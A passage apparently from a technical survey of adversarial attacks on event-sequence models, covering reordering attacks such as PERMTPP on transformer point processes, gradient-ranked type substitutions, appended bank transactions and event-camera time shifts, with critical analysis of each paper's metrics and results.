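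Neither definition explains the fit to the attacked events. Its background rate of 0.998 implies about 4.3 events per unit of time if the branching ratio is 0.77, and a rate that keeps growing if the ratio is 1. But shifting events doesn't change how many there are, and changing each gap by at most 0.2 doesn't come close to quadrupling the rate. The fitting procedure may have failed, or the researchers may have repeated events when assembling the altered inputs. Even the clean fit differs noticeably from the true values of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

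The fits to the models' predictions are more informative. FGSM, random-start FGSM, MI-FGSM and iterated FGSM gave almost the same parameters for the fully neural model, with $\beta$ between 0.777 and 0.784, which is consistent with their perturbations being nearly identical. The saliency attack shifted $\beta$ least, from 0.843 to 0.819, as expected, since it changes two entries and may have a sign error. Random replacement changed $\beta$ far more than gradient-guided replacement did, so following the gradient did not help to distort these parameters.

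### Crime reports before and during the pandemic

Khorshidi and colleagues used the Chicago data to test the effect of a natural change in the pattern of events. They trained both models on crimes reported from 2016 to 2018, then tested them separately on 2019 and on 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted the pattern. The fully neural model predicted the crimes better, but the researchers judged the exponential hazard model more robust because its mean negative log-likelihood changed by a smaller percentage.

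A percentage is a poor basis for that judgement, because the negative log-likelihood depends on the unit of time. Going from hours to minutes divides every probability density by 60 and adds $\log 60\approx4.09$ to the score for each event. With invented scores, this can reverse the ranking:

| | 2019 | 2020 | Rise in hours | Rise in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, score in hours | 1.00 | 1.20 | 20.0% | 3.9% |
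| Model B, score in hours | 1.50 | 1.75 | 16.7% | 4.5% |

Model B looks more robust than Model A when time is measured in hours, but less robust when it is measured in minutes. The absolute rise per event (0.20 for A and 0.25 for B) doesn't depend on the unit and is the better figure to report for an attack.

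## Attacks that change the order of events

The attacks by Khorshidi and colleagues move events in time and change their order only by accident. When events have marks, their order matters separately from their timing. For example, a shopper normally puts a product in the basket before paying, and the reverse order would be odd. Chakraborty and colleagues designed an attack, PERMTPP, that reorders events on purpose.

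Take a shopping log with four events, with times in hours:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | view, 1.0 | basket, 3.0 | purchase, 3.1 | view, 6.0 |
| Every event 5 hours later | view, 6.0 | basket, 8.0 | purchase, 8.1 | view, 11.0 |
| Basket event 0.2 hours later | view, 1.0 | purchase, 3.1 | basket, 3.2 | view, 6.0 |

The first two rows have identical times when measured from the first event: 0, 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0. The five-hour delay doesn't change these times, and neither would a five-year delay. The 12-minute delay in the last row moves the basket event after the purchase, which changes the order of events the model receives.

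Suppose a model predicts the next mark from the latest mark alone. It gives "view" a probability of 0.7 after a purchase, but only 0.1 after a basket event. If the basket event comes before the purchase, the log-probability of the final view is $\log 0.7 = -0.36$. If an attack delays the basket event until after the purchase, the log-probability drops to $\log 0.1 = -2.30$. Small changes to the delay have no effect unless they swap the two events, so the derivative is zero on either side of the swap and gives FGSM no direction in which to move the event. *SoftSort* (Prillo and Eisenschlos, 2020) explains that the operation that returns the sorted order has a discrete output, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Real models also respond to the times themselves and have non-zero gradients, but those gradients only describe the effect of moving events within their current order.

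### How the jump arises in a transformer

Chakraborty and colleagues attacked the model from *Transformer Hawkes Process* (Zuo, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The model turns each event into a vector by adding an encoding of its time to an encoding of its mark. Attention then builds a summary of the history at each event, using only that event and earlier ones. In the clean log, the summary at the basket event covers the first view and the basket event. Once a delay, however small, moves the basket event past the purchase, the summary also covers the purchase.

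With a single attention layer, the summary at the final view would hardly change, because the final view still attends to the same events at almost the same times. If the model has several layers, that summary can jump too, because the later layers take as input summaries that have already jumped.

The model's formulas use absolute times, so delaying every event by the same amount changes its output unless the software resets the clock before the model reads the events. Part of the intensity depends on $(t-t_j)/t_j$, where $t_j$ is the time of the latest event. One hour after the last event in the clean log, this fraction is 1/6. If every event is delayed by 5 hours, it is 1/11. If a tester resets the clock when measuring the change but not when running the model, an attacker can use such a delay to alter the output while the measured change stays at zero. If the reset places the first event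 at exactly zero, the fraction divides by zero until the second event.

### The distance between two event sequences

Chakraborty and colleagues measure times from the first event because most datasets don't record when monitoring began. For a clean sequence $\mathcal H$ and an altered sequence $\mathcal H'$, both sorted by time, their distance is

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal H,\mathcal H') = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big|(t'_i-t'_1)-(t_i-t_1)\big| + \rho_c\,\mathbf 1[c'_i\neq c_i]\Big).$$

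The first term adds up the differences in time, position by position. The second adds $\rho_c$ for every position where the marks differ, so $\rho_c$ sets how many hours one wrong mark is worth. In the example, the distance has little to do with how far any event moved:

| Change to the clean log | Largest shift of an event (hours) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every event 5 hours later | 5 | 0 |
| Basket event 0.05 hours later | 0.05 | 0.05 |
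| Basket event 0.2 hours later | 0.2 | $0.2 + 2\rho_c$ |
| First view 0.1 hours later | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Purchase and final view trade places | 2.9 | $2\rho_c$ |

The result in the fourth row comes from resetting the clock at the first event. Moving that event changes the measured time of every other event, so in a sequence of 500 events, the total measured change is 499 times as large as when a later event moves by the same amount.

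The last row is more troubling because the distance ignores how far the events moved. The purchase moves from 3.1 to 6.0 hours and the view moves from 6.0 to 3.1, so the sorted list of times stays the same. The distance counts only two wrong marks, and it would count the same two if the events had been a week apart.

The time term comes from Xiao, Farajtabar and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Learning of Deep Generative Point Process Models*. They pair the events of one sequence with those of the other to minimize the total movement. For events without marks, the best pairing is first with first, second with second and so on, and the total equals the area between the two curves that count events over time. Trading two unmarked events rightly adds no movement, because they are interchangeable. A stricter distance for marked events, which are not interchangeable, would pair only events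 with the same mark. The trade in the last row would then count as 5.8 hours of movement.

Xiao and colleagues also use a fixed clock, under which the common delay of 5 hours would count as a distance of 20. To compare sequences of different lengths, their distance treats each unmatched event as if it had moved to the end of the observation period. PERMTPP doesn't need this because it never adds or deletes events.

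### Choosing the order with a soft permutation

In PERMTPP, the attacker first chooses a new order of events and then looks for time shifts that produce it, whereas the usual approach is to add noise and sort the result. For the swap in the example, the chosen order is view, purchase, basket, view. The original times in that order are 1.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 6.0, and the shifted times must increase from each event to the next.

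An attack cannot try every order, because an average sequence in the Taobao shopping data has 51 events, which can be arranged in about $1.6\times10^{66}$ ways. An order can be written as a matrix $P$ with $P_{ij} = 1$ if event $j$ goes to position $i$ and 0 otherwise, so each row and each column contains a single 1. PERMTPP relaxes this to a soft permutation, a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1, which the attack can adjust smoothly using gradients.

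The method for producing the soft permutation matrix comes from *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (Mena, Belanger and colleagues, 2018). A small network takes the model's summaries of events $i$ and $j$ and outputs a score $S_{ij}$, which is high if event $j$ should go to position $i$. The algorithm computes $\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature setting, then repeatedly divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum.

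Here is the calculation for the first three events of the log, with $\tau = 1$ and scores that favour swapping the second and third:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&1&2\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \exp(S)=\begin{pmatrix}7.39&1&1\\1&2.72&7.39\\1&7.39&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing the rows by their sums of 9.39, 11.11 and 9.39 gives the matrix on the left below. Its columns add up to 0.98, 1.14 and 0.88, so the second event is in too much demand and the third in too little. Dividing by those sums gives the matrix in the middle, whose rows are now slightly off. After a few more rounds the numbers settle at the matrix on the right:

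$$\begin{pmatrix}0.79&0.11&0.11\\0.09&0.24&0.67\\0.11&0.79&0.11\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.09&0.12\\0.09&0.22&0.76\\0.11&0.69&0.12\end{pmatrix}\to\cdots\to\begin{pmatrix}0.79&0.09&0.12\\0.09&0.18&0.73\\0.12&0.73&0.14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second position now consists of 73% of the purchase, 18% of the basket event and 9% of the view. Applying the matrix to the times 1.0, 3.0 and 3.1 gives 1.43, 2.90 and 2.77, whereas the hard swap would give 1.0, 3.1 and 3.0. Halving the temperature raises the two entries of 0.73 to 0.93 and brings the times to 1.08, 3.07 and 2.95. Mena and colleagues prove that, apart from ties, the matrix approaches the best hard permutation as $\tau$ goes to zero. However, the gradient vanishes as $\tau$ shrinks, so the temperature has to be a compromise between approximating a hard permutation and keeping a usable gradient.

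"Gumbel" refers to random noise that Mena and colleagues add to the scores before dividing by $\tau$, so that repeated runs sample different orders. Chakraborty and colleagues omit the noise from their printed formula, so anyone reimplementing the attack has to decide whether to include it.

Blended events are a bigger worry, because real logs don't contain events that are, for example, 73% purchase and 18% basket. Mena and colleagues suggest switching to the hard permutation after training, but the published description of PERMTPP doesn't include this rounding step. If the tests gave blended events to the model, part of the damage could come from inputs that no attacker could inject.

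Long sequences may also be a problem. In a test by Mena and colleagues, networks of this kind sorted lists of up to 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 almost without error. When the numbers were between 1000 and 1001, the networks made at least one mistake in every list of 80. Sequences in two of the PERMTPP datasets average 300 and 500 events, and the matrix for 500 events has 250,000 entries.

### Time shifts, the order penalty and the joint objective

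A second network takes the reordered events and outputs a shift $\delta_i$ for each, so the altered times are $t'_i = t_{\pi_i}+\delta_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the event placed at position $i$. This network uses attention over the current and earlier positions, but the permutation scores depend on the whole sequence. The attack therefore suits someone who can edit a stored log, but not someone who must alter each event as it happens.

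To make the altered times follow the chosen order, the attacker adds a penalty:

$$\mathrm{Order} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\max\big(0,\;t_{\pi_i}+\delta_i-t_{\pi_{i+1}}-\delta_{i+1}\big).$$

Each term measures how much later an event comes than the one that should follow it. For the swap in the example, the penalty starts at $3.1-3.0 = 0.1$. Moving the purchase 0.06 hours earlier and the basket event 0.06 hours later gives 3.04 and 3.06, and the penalty drops to zero. A further term keeps the first time positive. A penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them, so the finished sequence still needs a check.

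Both networks train together on a set of sequences, with the attacked model's parameters fixed, to minimise

$$\sum_{\mathcal H}\Big(\log p(\mathcal H\mid\mathcal H') + \rho_D\,\mathrm{Dist}_{\text{train}}(\mathcal H,\mathcal H') + \rho_O\,\mathrm{Order}\Big).$$

The first term is the prediction objective for event sequences, the log-likelihood of the true events given the altered history. The weights $\rho_D$ and $\rho_O$ set how strongly the attack favors staying close to the original sequence and keeping the times in order. After training, the networks produce an altered sequence in one pass, much as GENADA does for time-series classifiers.

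The distance in this objective differs from the one in the definition:

$$\mathrm{Dist}_{\text{train}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(|t'_i-t_i| + \rho_c\big(1-m(c_i\mid\mathcal H')\big)\Big).$$

The measure of change used in training doesn't subtract the time of the first event, as the definition does. Delaying every event by 5 hours therefore counts as a change of 20 instead of 0, so training doesn't encourage the networks to use such delays. Moving only the first event by 0.1 counts as 0.1 in training but 0.3 under the definition, and this gap grows with the length of the sequence. The networks may therefore favour changes that count as small in training but large in testing.

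The mark term also differs, using $m(c_i\mid\mathcal H')$, the probability that the attacked model gives to the true mark, instead of a count of wrong marks. As printed, this works against the attack, since lowering that probability improves the likelihood term but worsens the distance term. With $k = \rho_D\rho_c$, the two terms add up to $\log m - k\,m$ plus a constant, and the derivative of this sum is $1/m-k$. If $k$ is 2 and the model gives the true mark a probability above 0.5, the attacker gains by making the model more confident in the true mark. A simpler penalty without this conflict is the total weight that each position in the soft permutation gives to events whose mark differs from the original.

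### Results on models trained on clean data

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PERMTPP on four datasets: Taobao (17 marks), Twitter (3), Electricity (5) and Health (5). They held back 20% of the sequences for testing and compared PERMTPP with PGD, MI-FGSM and two attacks from *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, RTS-D and RTS-P. RTS-D runs PGD, then keeps only the changes to the few series that changed most. RTS-P samples sparse changes from a learned probability distribution. PGD and MI-FGSM were designed for images, and the two RTS attacks for parallel series of readings.

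The mark accuracy in the white-box tests, in percent, was:

| Attack | Taobao | Twitter | Electricity | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.70 | 60.45 | 92.95 | 63.68 |
| PGD | 18.43 | 59.86 | 92.90 | 63.63 |
| MI-FGSM | 19.52 | 59.84 | 92.91 | 63.61 |
| RTS-D | 28.94 | 59.74 | 92.78 | 63.52 |
| RTS-P | 42.52 | 58.90 | 92.83 | 62.87 |
| PERMTPP | 9.21 | 55.84 | 87.96 | 42.64 |

The mean absolute errors of the time predictions were:

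| Attack | Taobao | Twitter | Electricity | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.973 | 0.082 | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| PGD | 0.708 | 0.101 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.730 | 0.103 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| RTS-D | 0.923 | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.051 |
| RTS-P | 1.309 | 0.187 | 0.070 | 0.155 |
| PERMTPP | 1.350 | 0.120 | 0.078 | 0.230 |

PERMTPP caused the largest fall in mark accuracy on every dataset. The contrast with PGD was greatest on Health, where PGD lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points and PERMTPP by 21. On Taobao, PGD alone lowered mark accuracy by nearly three quarters as much as PERMTPP did, but unlike PERMTPP it did not make the time predictions worse.

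PERMTPP was a weaker attack than RTS-P on Twitter's time error (0.120 versus 0.187) and, in the black-box tests, on both Twitter (0.115 versus 0.191) and Electricity (0.053 versus 0.063). The paper's text reports that PERMTPP had the best result in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but its table shows 13.

"Black-box" here means that the attacker computed the changes on a surrogate with the same design and the same training data as the target, and a different random seed. That is about the easiest transfer there is, yet much of PERMTPP's advantage disappeared. The table gives the fall in mark accuracy in percentage points:

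| | Taobao | Twitter | Electricity | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERMTPP, white-box | 34.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| PERMTPP, other seed | 27.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| PGD, white-box | 25.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PGD, other seed | 24.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On Health, changing only the seed removed nine tenths of the effect. The networks there had apparently learned the quirks of one trained model rather than a reordering that confuses this kind of model in general. On Taobao and Twitter, most of the effect remained.

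### Why PGD and momentum did so little

On datasets other than Taobao, PGD and MI-FGSM barely changed the marks. Their steps follow the gradient with respect to event times, which carries no information about the effect of swapping two events. When a step does swap two events, the new order may not hurt the model, but the changed marks still count towards the distance.

The distance also puts sign steps at a disadvantage because it limits the total change instead of the change to each event. With a total time budget of one hour for a 500-event sequence, a sign attack can shift each event by about 7 seconds, while an attacker who chooses which events to move could shift ten of them by 6 minutes each. This probably helps explain why RTS-P, which makes sparse changes, beat PGD on time error everywhere.

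Common marks can also hide the effect of an attack. On average, the most frequent mark in an Electricity sequence occurs about 65 times as often as the least frequent. Swapping two neighbouring events with the same mark leaves the sequence of marks unchanged, and a model that mostly predicts the most common mark can be right over 90% of the time regardless of the history.

The time error on Taobao may have improved because PGD lowered the likelihood, and a lower likelihood can accompany a better point prediction. Suppose the true gap is 1 hour and the model predicts an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 hours. The error is 1 hour and the log-likelihood is $-\log 2-0.5 = -1.19$. If an attack shrinks the predicted mean to 0.4 hours, the log-likelihood falls to −1.58, but the error also falls, to 0.6 hours.

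The time and mark terms of the objective can also conflict. *Preventing Conflicting Gradients in Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes* (Bosser and Ben Taieb, 2024) compares the gradients of the time and mark losses during training of several point-process models. For the transformer that Chakraborty and colleagues attacked, the two gradients pointed in opposing directions in 57% of updates on a music-listening dataset and 82% on an online-course dataset. These gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, so they only suggest that the gradients with respect to event times conflict as well. The time gradient was larger in most of those conflicts, which doesn't fit the Taobao result, where PGD harmed mark predictions but not time predictions.

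Weak tuning may have contributed. On Electricity, PGD raised the time error to 0.015 with the target's own gradients and to 0.038 with the surrogate's. The target's gradients are better information for the attack, so using them should not make it less than half as damaging. Either PGD searched poorly, or the likelihood it was lowering was only weakly related to the time error.

### Matched distances and a single architecture

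Chakraborty and colleagues could not set the distance directly for the competing attacks, so they kept all the distances within 10% of each other. A difference that small can't explain the result on Health, where PERMTPP's effect on the marks was about 400 times PGD's, but it could explain some of the closer results. PERMTPP raised the white-box time error by 12% more than RTS-P did on Taobao, and by 9% more than RTS-D did on Electricity. If the effect is roughly proportional to the distance, a 10% difference in distance is enough to put either ranking in doubt.

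The choice of $\rho_c$ matters more than the tolerance. Swapping two events adds $2\rho_c$ to the distance however far apart they are, so when $\rho_c$ is small, reordering barely increases the distance. Two attacks can then have equal distances even if one shifts every event by a few seconds and the other rearranges the whole log. The published results include neither $\rho_c$ nor the distances, so readers cannot judge whether the altered sequences would pass as originals. Random swaps at the same distance would be a useful control. If they reduce accuracy nearly as much as PERMTPP does, the model is simply sensitive to order, and PERMTPP's trained networks add little.

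The formulas score reordered events by pairing each true event with the altered event at the same position. In the log with the late basket event, the model predicts the third event from a view and a purchase, but the correct answer is still "purchase". A good model would predict something else, because the purchase has already happened in the altered log. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be a reasonable response to a changed history. Scoring only the events after the last altered one would avoid this.

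All these results come from one architecture. A recurrent network updates its summary one event at a time, so a swap can affect every later prediction and might do more damage than in a transformer. Bosser and Ben Taieb found that how often the time and mark losses conflict varies widely between designs. On the online-course data, the rate ranged from 31% for a recurrent model to 87% for another attention-based model. PGD's mixture of better times and worse marks could easily look different on another model, and so could PERMTPP's lead.

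## Event types and event-camera data, where gradients meet discrete inputs

PERMTPP rearranges marked events, but it isn't designed to change an event's type. Image attacks can't do this directly either. Suppose the software stores "purchase" as type 3 and "refund" as type 4. An FGSM step of 0.1 from "purchase" gives type 3.1, which doesn't exist. The numbering is also arbitrary, so type 3 is no more similar to type 4 than to type 9.

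Many networks avoid the arbitrary numbering with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the event's type and 0 everywhere else. A sign step moves every entry by $\varepsilon$, and the result still isn't a type. Rounding the entries restores the clean input whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, as *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) points out for binary inputs. Above 0.5, an L-infinity budget lets the attacker replace every event with any other type. Attacks on types therefore usually use an L0 budget, which limits the number of events that change.

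### Stepping between embeddings

Inside the network, each type has an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this gradient to attack a recurrent network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They noted that FGSM works on recurrent networks when the inputs are continuous, but only a finite set of embeddings corresponds to real words. For each word they attacked, they determined whether each embedding coordinate should rise or fall to make the current label less likely. They then substituted the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original's in the directions that best matched those changes.

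The attack changed the network's label for all 2,000 training reviews, which averaged 71.06 words, by replacing an average of 9.18 words in each. The network had classified them all correctly, but its accuracy on test reviews was only 78%, and Papernot and colleagues give no attack results for those. The substitutions were also easy to spot. In a review that began "I wouldn't rent this one", the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent".

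A common variant takes an FGSM step from the embedding and snaps to the nearest real type. The step can be too small to change the type, or it can snap to a type that is predicted to raise the loss less than another would. For example, let "purchase" have the two-dimensional embedding $(0, 0)$, "basket" $(0.2, 1.2)$ and "refund" $(1, -0.5)$, and let the gradient at "purchase" be $(1, 0.1)$. The sign step leads to $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$. Up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.53, the nearest type is still "purchase", so the attack changes nothing. Any larger step snaps to "basket", and no step size selects "refund". But to first order, "refund" would raise the loss by $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$ and "basket" by only $0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32$.

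### Ranking substitutions by their gradient

The attacker can skip the step and compare the predicted increases directly. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of event $i$, replacing type $a$ with type $b$ should raise the loss by about

$$g_i\cdot(e_b - e_a),$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this ranking for text, using the equivalent derivatives with respect to one-hot vectors. One forward and one backward pass score every possible substitution at every position. To change several characters, they ran a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partial solutions and recomputes the gradient after each change.

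The formula's weakness is that it extrapolates in a straight line from one type to another, and the two may be far apart. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, provide a measure of how often gradients are misleading. They attacked a recurrent classifier for network intrusions, whose inputs have 20 entries with 1,103 possible categories each. Two of their baselines differ only in how they choose which entries to change. One picks the entries with the largest gradients, and the other tries changes and picks those entries whose changes raise the loss most. Both then search for the best replacement categories.

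| Attack on the intrusion classifier | Success, 1 change | Time | Success, 5 changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries chosen by gradient, greedy search | 41.5% | 2.1 s | 82.4% | 4.6 s |
| Entries chosen by trial, greedy search | 66.1% | 35.4 s | 91.2% | 43.2 s |
| Continuous relaxation | 67.6% | 14.0 s | 96.6% | 14.6 s |

When only one change was allowed, the gradient-based attack missed more than a third of the successes that trial and error found. Trial and error is practical for many event models. An average Taobao sequence has 51 events, each with one of 17 possible marks, so checking every one-event substitution exactly takes $51\times16 = 816$ forward passes.

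### Relaxing the choice of type

The last row of the table shows Xu and colleagues' own method, which replaces each entry's category with a probability distribution $\pi_i$ over all categories, much as PERMTPP replaces an order with a soft permutation. Gradient ascent adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected loss. At each step, the attack uses Gumbel noise and a temperature to draw blended inputs from the distributions, so that the loss has a gradient with respect to $\pi_i$. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) describes an earlier method that trains such a relaxation on a whole dataset in advance, because greedy search needs too many model evaluations when there are many inputs to attack.

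To limit the number of changes, Xu and colleagues penalise the sum of $-\log\pi_i(x_i)$ once it exceeds a threshold, where $\pi_i(x_i)$ is the probability that entry $i$ stays unchanged. This sum is a poor measure of how many entries change. Ten entries that each change with probability 0.1 add 1.05 to the sum, while one entry that changes with probability 0.99 adds 4.6, although both cases average about one change. The penalty therefore favours spreading the probability over many entries, and some sequences drawn from such a distribution will exceed the budget.

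Blended inputs are the other danger, because a loss that is high for a mixture of categories may be low for each category on its own. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026), which attacks training data by changing whole-number counts, bounds how much rounding can weaken a relaxed attack when the objective is smooth. The bound is small when the relaxed solution is close to whole numbers. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing 100 samples from the final distribution and counting a success only if one of them fools the model within the budget. They also repeat the attack with several thresholds, which gives the relaxation more attempts than the greedy searches.

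The relaxation is most useful when there are many categories. On gene sequences with 60 positions and only 5 categories, trying out single changes succeeded 72.1% of the time and took 0.9 seconds. The relaxation had the same success rate but took 3.3 seconds.

### Adding transactions to a bank history

A bank customer can't change past purchases but can make new ones. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, designed attacks around this limit. Each transaction has a merchant category (such as "drugstore" or "ATM"), an amount and a time. The models use the transaction history to predict a customer's age group, whether the customer will leave the bank, or whether a loan will default. The main attack appends random transactions to the history, takes FGSM steps on the embeddings of the new merchant categories only, and replaces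 each resulting embedding with that of the nearest category. It appended six transactions for the loan data and four for the other datasets, where histories average 42 to 86 transactions.

The table shows how many predictions changed. In the white-box column, the attacker has access to the target model, a GRU (a type of recurrent network). In the next column, the surrogate is another GRU trained on different customers' data. In the last column, the surrogate is a convolutional network and the target is an LSTM, another type of recurrent network.

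| Prediction task | White-box | Transfer, GRU to GRU | Transfer, convolutional to LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Age group, second dataset | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Customer leaving | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Loan default | 86% | 56% | 36% |

Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks get much weaker when the surrogate and target have different designs, but this attack did better across designs on two of the four tasks. The comparison also changes both the surrogate and the target, so it can't isolate the effect of a mismatch.

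These figures measure whether predictions changed, not whether they were wrong. Fursov and colleagues describe "adversarial accuracy" as the share of examples still classified correctly, but their formula counts predictions that stay the same. The GRU classified only 56% of customers correctly in the first age dataset, so some of the changed predictions were probably corrections. Their tables of success rates also have no row for randomly chosen transactions, which might change many predictions of such an uncertain model.

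The attack produced implausible histories. It used only about 8% of the available merchant categories, and 11% of the transactions it added belonged to a category already in the customer's history. A separate detector recognised the altered histories with at least 99% accuracy on all four datasets. Another attack replaces existing transactions with ones proposed by a language model trained on transactions. The detector's accuracy against it was between 42% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%, but the attacker has to be able to change past transactions. When the language model could only append transactions, the detector's accuracy was at least 96%.

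Limiting the transaction amount barely weakened the attack. In a separate test with one appended transaction, the attack changed 91% of predictions with a limit of 300 and 96% with a limit of 100,000. Fursov and colleagues infer that the model gets most of its information from the merchant category.

A newer attack in *πCreds* (2026) sets its budget as a total cost and uses no gradient. It fills the new slots with copies of the cheapest transaction, then repeatedly picks a slot at random, tries several affordable replacements and keeps any that raise the loss. At the end, it works out the correct answer for the extended history and counts a success only if the model's answer is wrong. Fursov and colleagues' measure has no such check, though new purchases can change the correct answer, since a customer who takes on more spending may really have become more likely to default.

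Appending events is a natural threat model for other event logs too. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) explains that attacks on malware detectors usually insert extra actions into the log, because deleting or changing the malware's own actions could break it.

### Event cameras and the edges of time bins

Event cameras produce a different mix of discrete and continuous data. An ordinary camera records a full image at fixed intervals, whereas each pixel in an event camera independently emits an event when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a set amount. An event consists of a position $(x, y)$, a time $t$ and a polarity $p$, which is $+1$ if the pixel brightened and $-1$ if it darkened. The times are real numbers, so at first sight they suit a gradient attack better than merchant categories do.

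The trouble comes from preprocessing. Single events carry little information, so many systems divide time into bins and count the events at each pixel in each bin, which turns the stream into a short sequence of images called frames. Take bins of 10 milliseconds and an event at 17 ms. The columns for smooth weights show an alternative, in which an event contributes $\max(0,\,1-|t-c|/10)$ to the bin centred at time $c$:

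| Time of the event | Count, 10–20 ms | Count, 20–30 ms | Smooth weight, 10–20 ms | Smooth weight, 20–30 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 19 ms | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 21 ms | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose events are counted in 10 ms bins, with a boundary at 20 ms. Moving an event from 17 to 19 ms changes neither bin's count, so the gradient with respect to its time is zero and FGSM leaves the event where it is. Between 19 and 21 ms, the counts jump. If smooth weights instead split the event between the two bins, each millisecond moves 0.1 from one bin to the other, so the attack has a gradient to follow. Forecasters that convert readings into a fixed set of tokens have the same zero-gradient problem as the counts.

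### Moving and adding camera events with PGD

Lee and Myung (2022), in *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-Based Data*, attacked networks that use smooth weights, either like those above or produced by a small learned network. They note that earlier attacks altered the binned images, which is of little use to an attacker because an altered image can't be converted back into events. They instead run three steps of PGD on the event times.

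The attack can also add events. The attacker places "null events" with a time of zero at pixels that recorded nothing. In these networks an empty pixel already has the value zero, so the null events don't change the prediction, but the loss has a gradient with respect to their times. The attack uses these gradients to make the discrete choice of which pixels get a new event, keeping the 1% of null events with the largest gradients. It then gives them random times and refines those times with PGD.

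On N-Caltech101, a set of object photographs recorded by a moving event camera, shifting events changed the prediction of a network with ten time bins 95.5% of the time. Adding events did so 14.7% of the time, and doing both 95.9%. The headline figure of 97.95% is the combined attack's average over seven networks.

Larger shifts did not always make the attack more successful. Against the ten-bin network, success fell from 95.5% to 90.7% as the budget grew from 10% to 25% of the recording's length. Lee and Myung suggest this happens because the camera repeats its motion, so a large shift can move an event into another bin that contains much the same pattern. They therefore make the budget inversely proportional to the number of bins. With ten bins, a budget of 10% of the recording still lets an event move by the full width of a bin. They call the changes imperceptible based on pictures of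 the binned data, which are a poor guide to how far the events moved in time.

Adversarial examples made on the ten-bin network fooled a one-bin network only 0.72% of the time. A direct attack on the one-bin network with the same small budget succeeded 86% of the time, so the budget can't be the main reason. Lee and Myung's explanation is that the changes in separate narrow bins cancel when a single wide bin merges them.

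### Treating events as points in space and time

Some newer networks process events as a cloud of points with coordinates $x$, $y$ and $t$ instead of binning them. *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacks these networks by moving the points in all three coordinates. Polarity stays fixed, which avoids the problem of discrete types. The attack minimises a classification loss plus a penalty on the distance from the original points, and it spreads each event's perturbation to its neighbours so that nearby events move together.

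It succeeded every time on three datasets and three networks. On DVS Gesture, a set of recorded hand gestures, the results against one of the networks, EventMamba, were:

| Attack | Success | L2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.1% | 44.5 |
| Iterated FGSM | 88.6% | 6.1 |
| C&W | 99.8% | 1.13 |
| Ren and colleagues' attack, without spreading | 99.9% | 1.16 |
| Ren and colleagues' attack | 100% | 1.02 |

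The older C&W attack also minimises the size of the perturbation, so most of the improvement over FGSM comes from penalising distance. Spreading the perturbation reduced its size by a further 12%. Simple defences that filter out or randomly drop points before classification cut the attack's success rate against EventMamba to 16–62%, depending on the dataset and defence.

A real camera also has whole-number pixel positions, so it couldn't report an event between two columns of pixels. Ren and colleagues don't claim that a sensor could produce their examples. Rounding the positions could undo small shifts, just as rounding undoes small changes to a one-hot vector.

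### Gradient-chosen shifts against matched random ones

Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, change only the times of events and keep every event inside its original coarse time window. They divide each DVS Gesture recording into 160 fine bins and group these into 20 windows of 8. The attacked models read the fine bins. If $G_s$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the count in fine bin $s$, moving one event from bin $s$ to bin $s'$ should raise the loss by about

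$$G_{s'} - G_s.$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues use the same ranking for characters, with letters in place of time bins. The attack makes the highest-ranked moves, recomputes the gradient periodically, and stops after moving a set share of the events.

For two of the models, Dipu and colleagues ran an unusually strict control. They took the exact list of shifts from each attacked recording, including their directions, and gave them to randomly chosen events that could make the same move without leaving their window. The attacked and control recordings therefore have the same number of moved events and the same distribution of shifts. Only the choice of events differs. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of recordings that the model first classified correctly and then got wrong, averaged over three training runs:

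| Model | Clean accuracy | 2% of events moved: attack | 2%: control | 10% moved: attack | 10%: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (GRU) | 85.5% | 68.6% | 0.15% | 98.7% | 2.2% |
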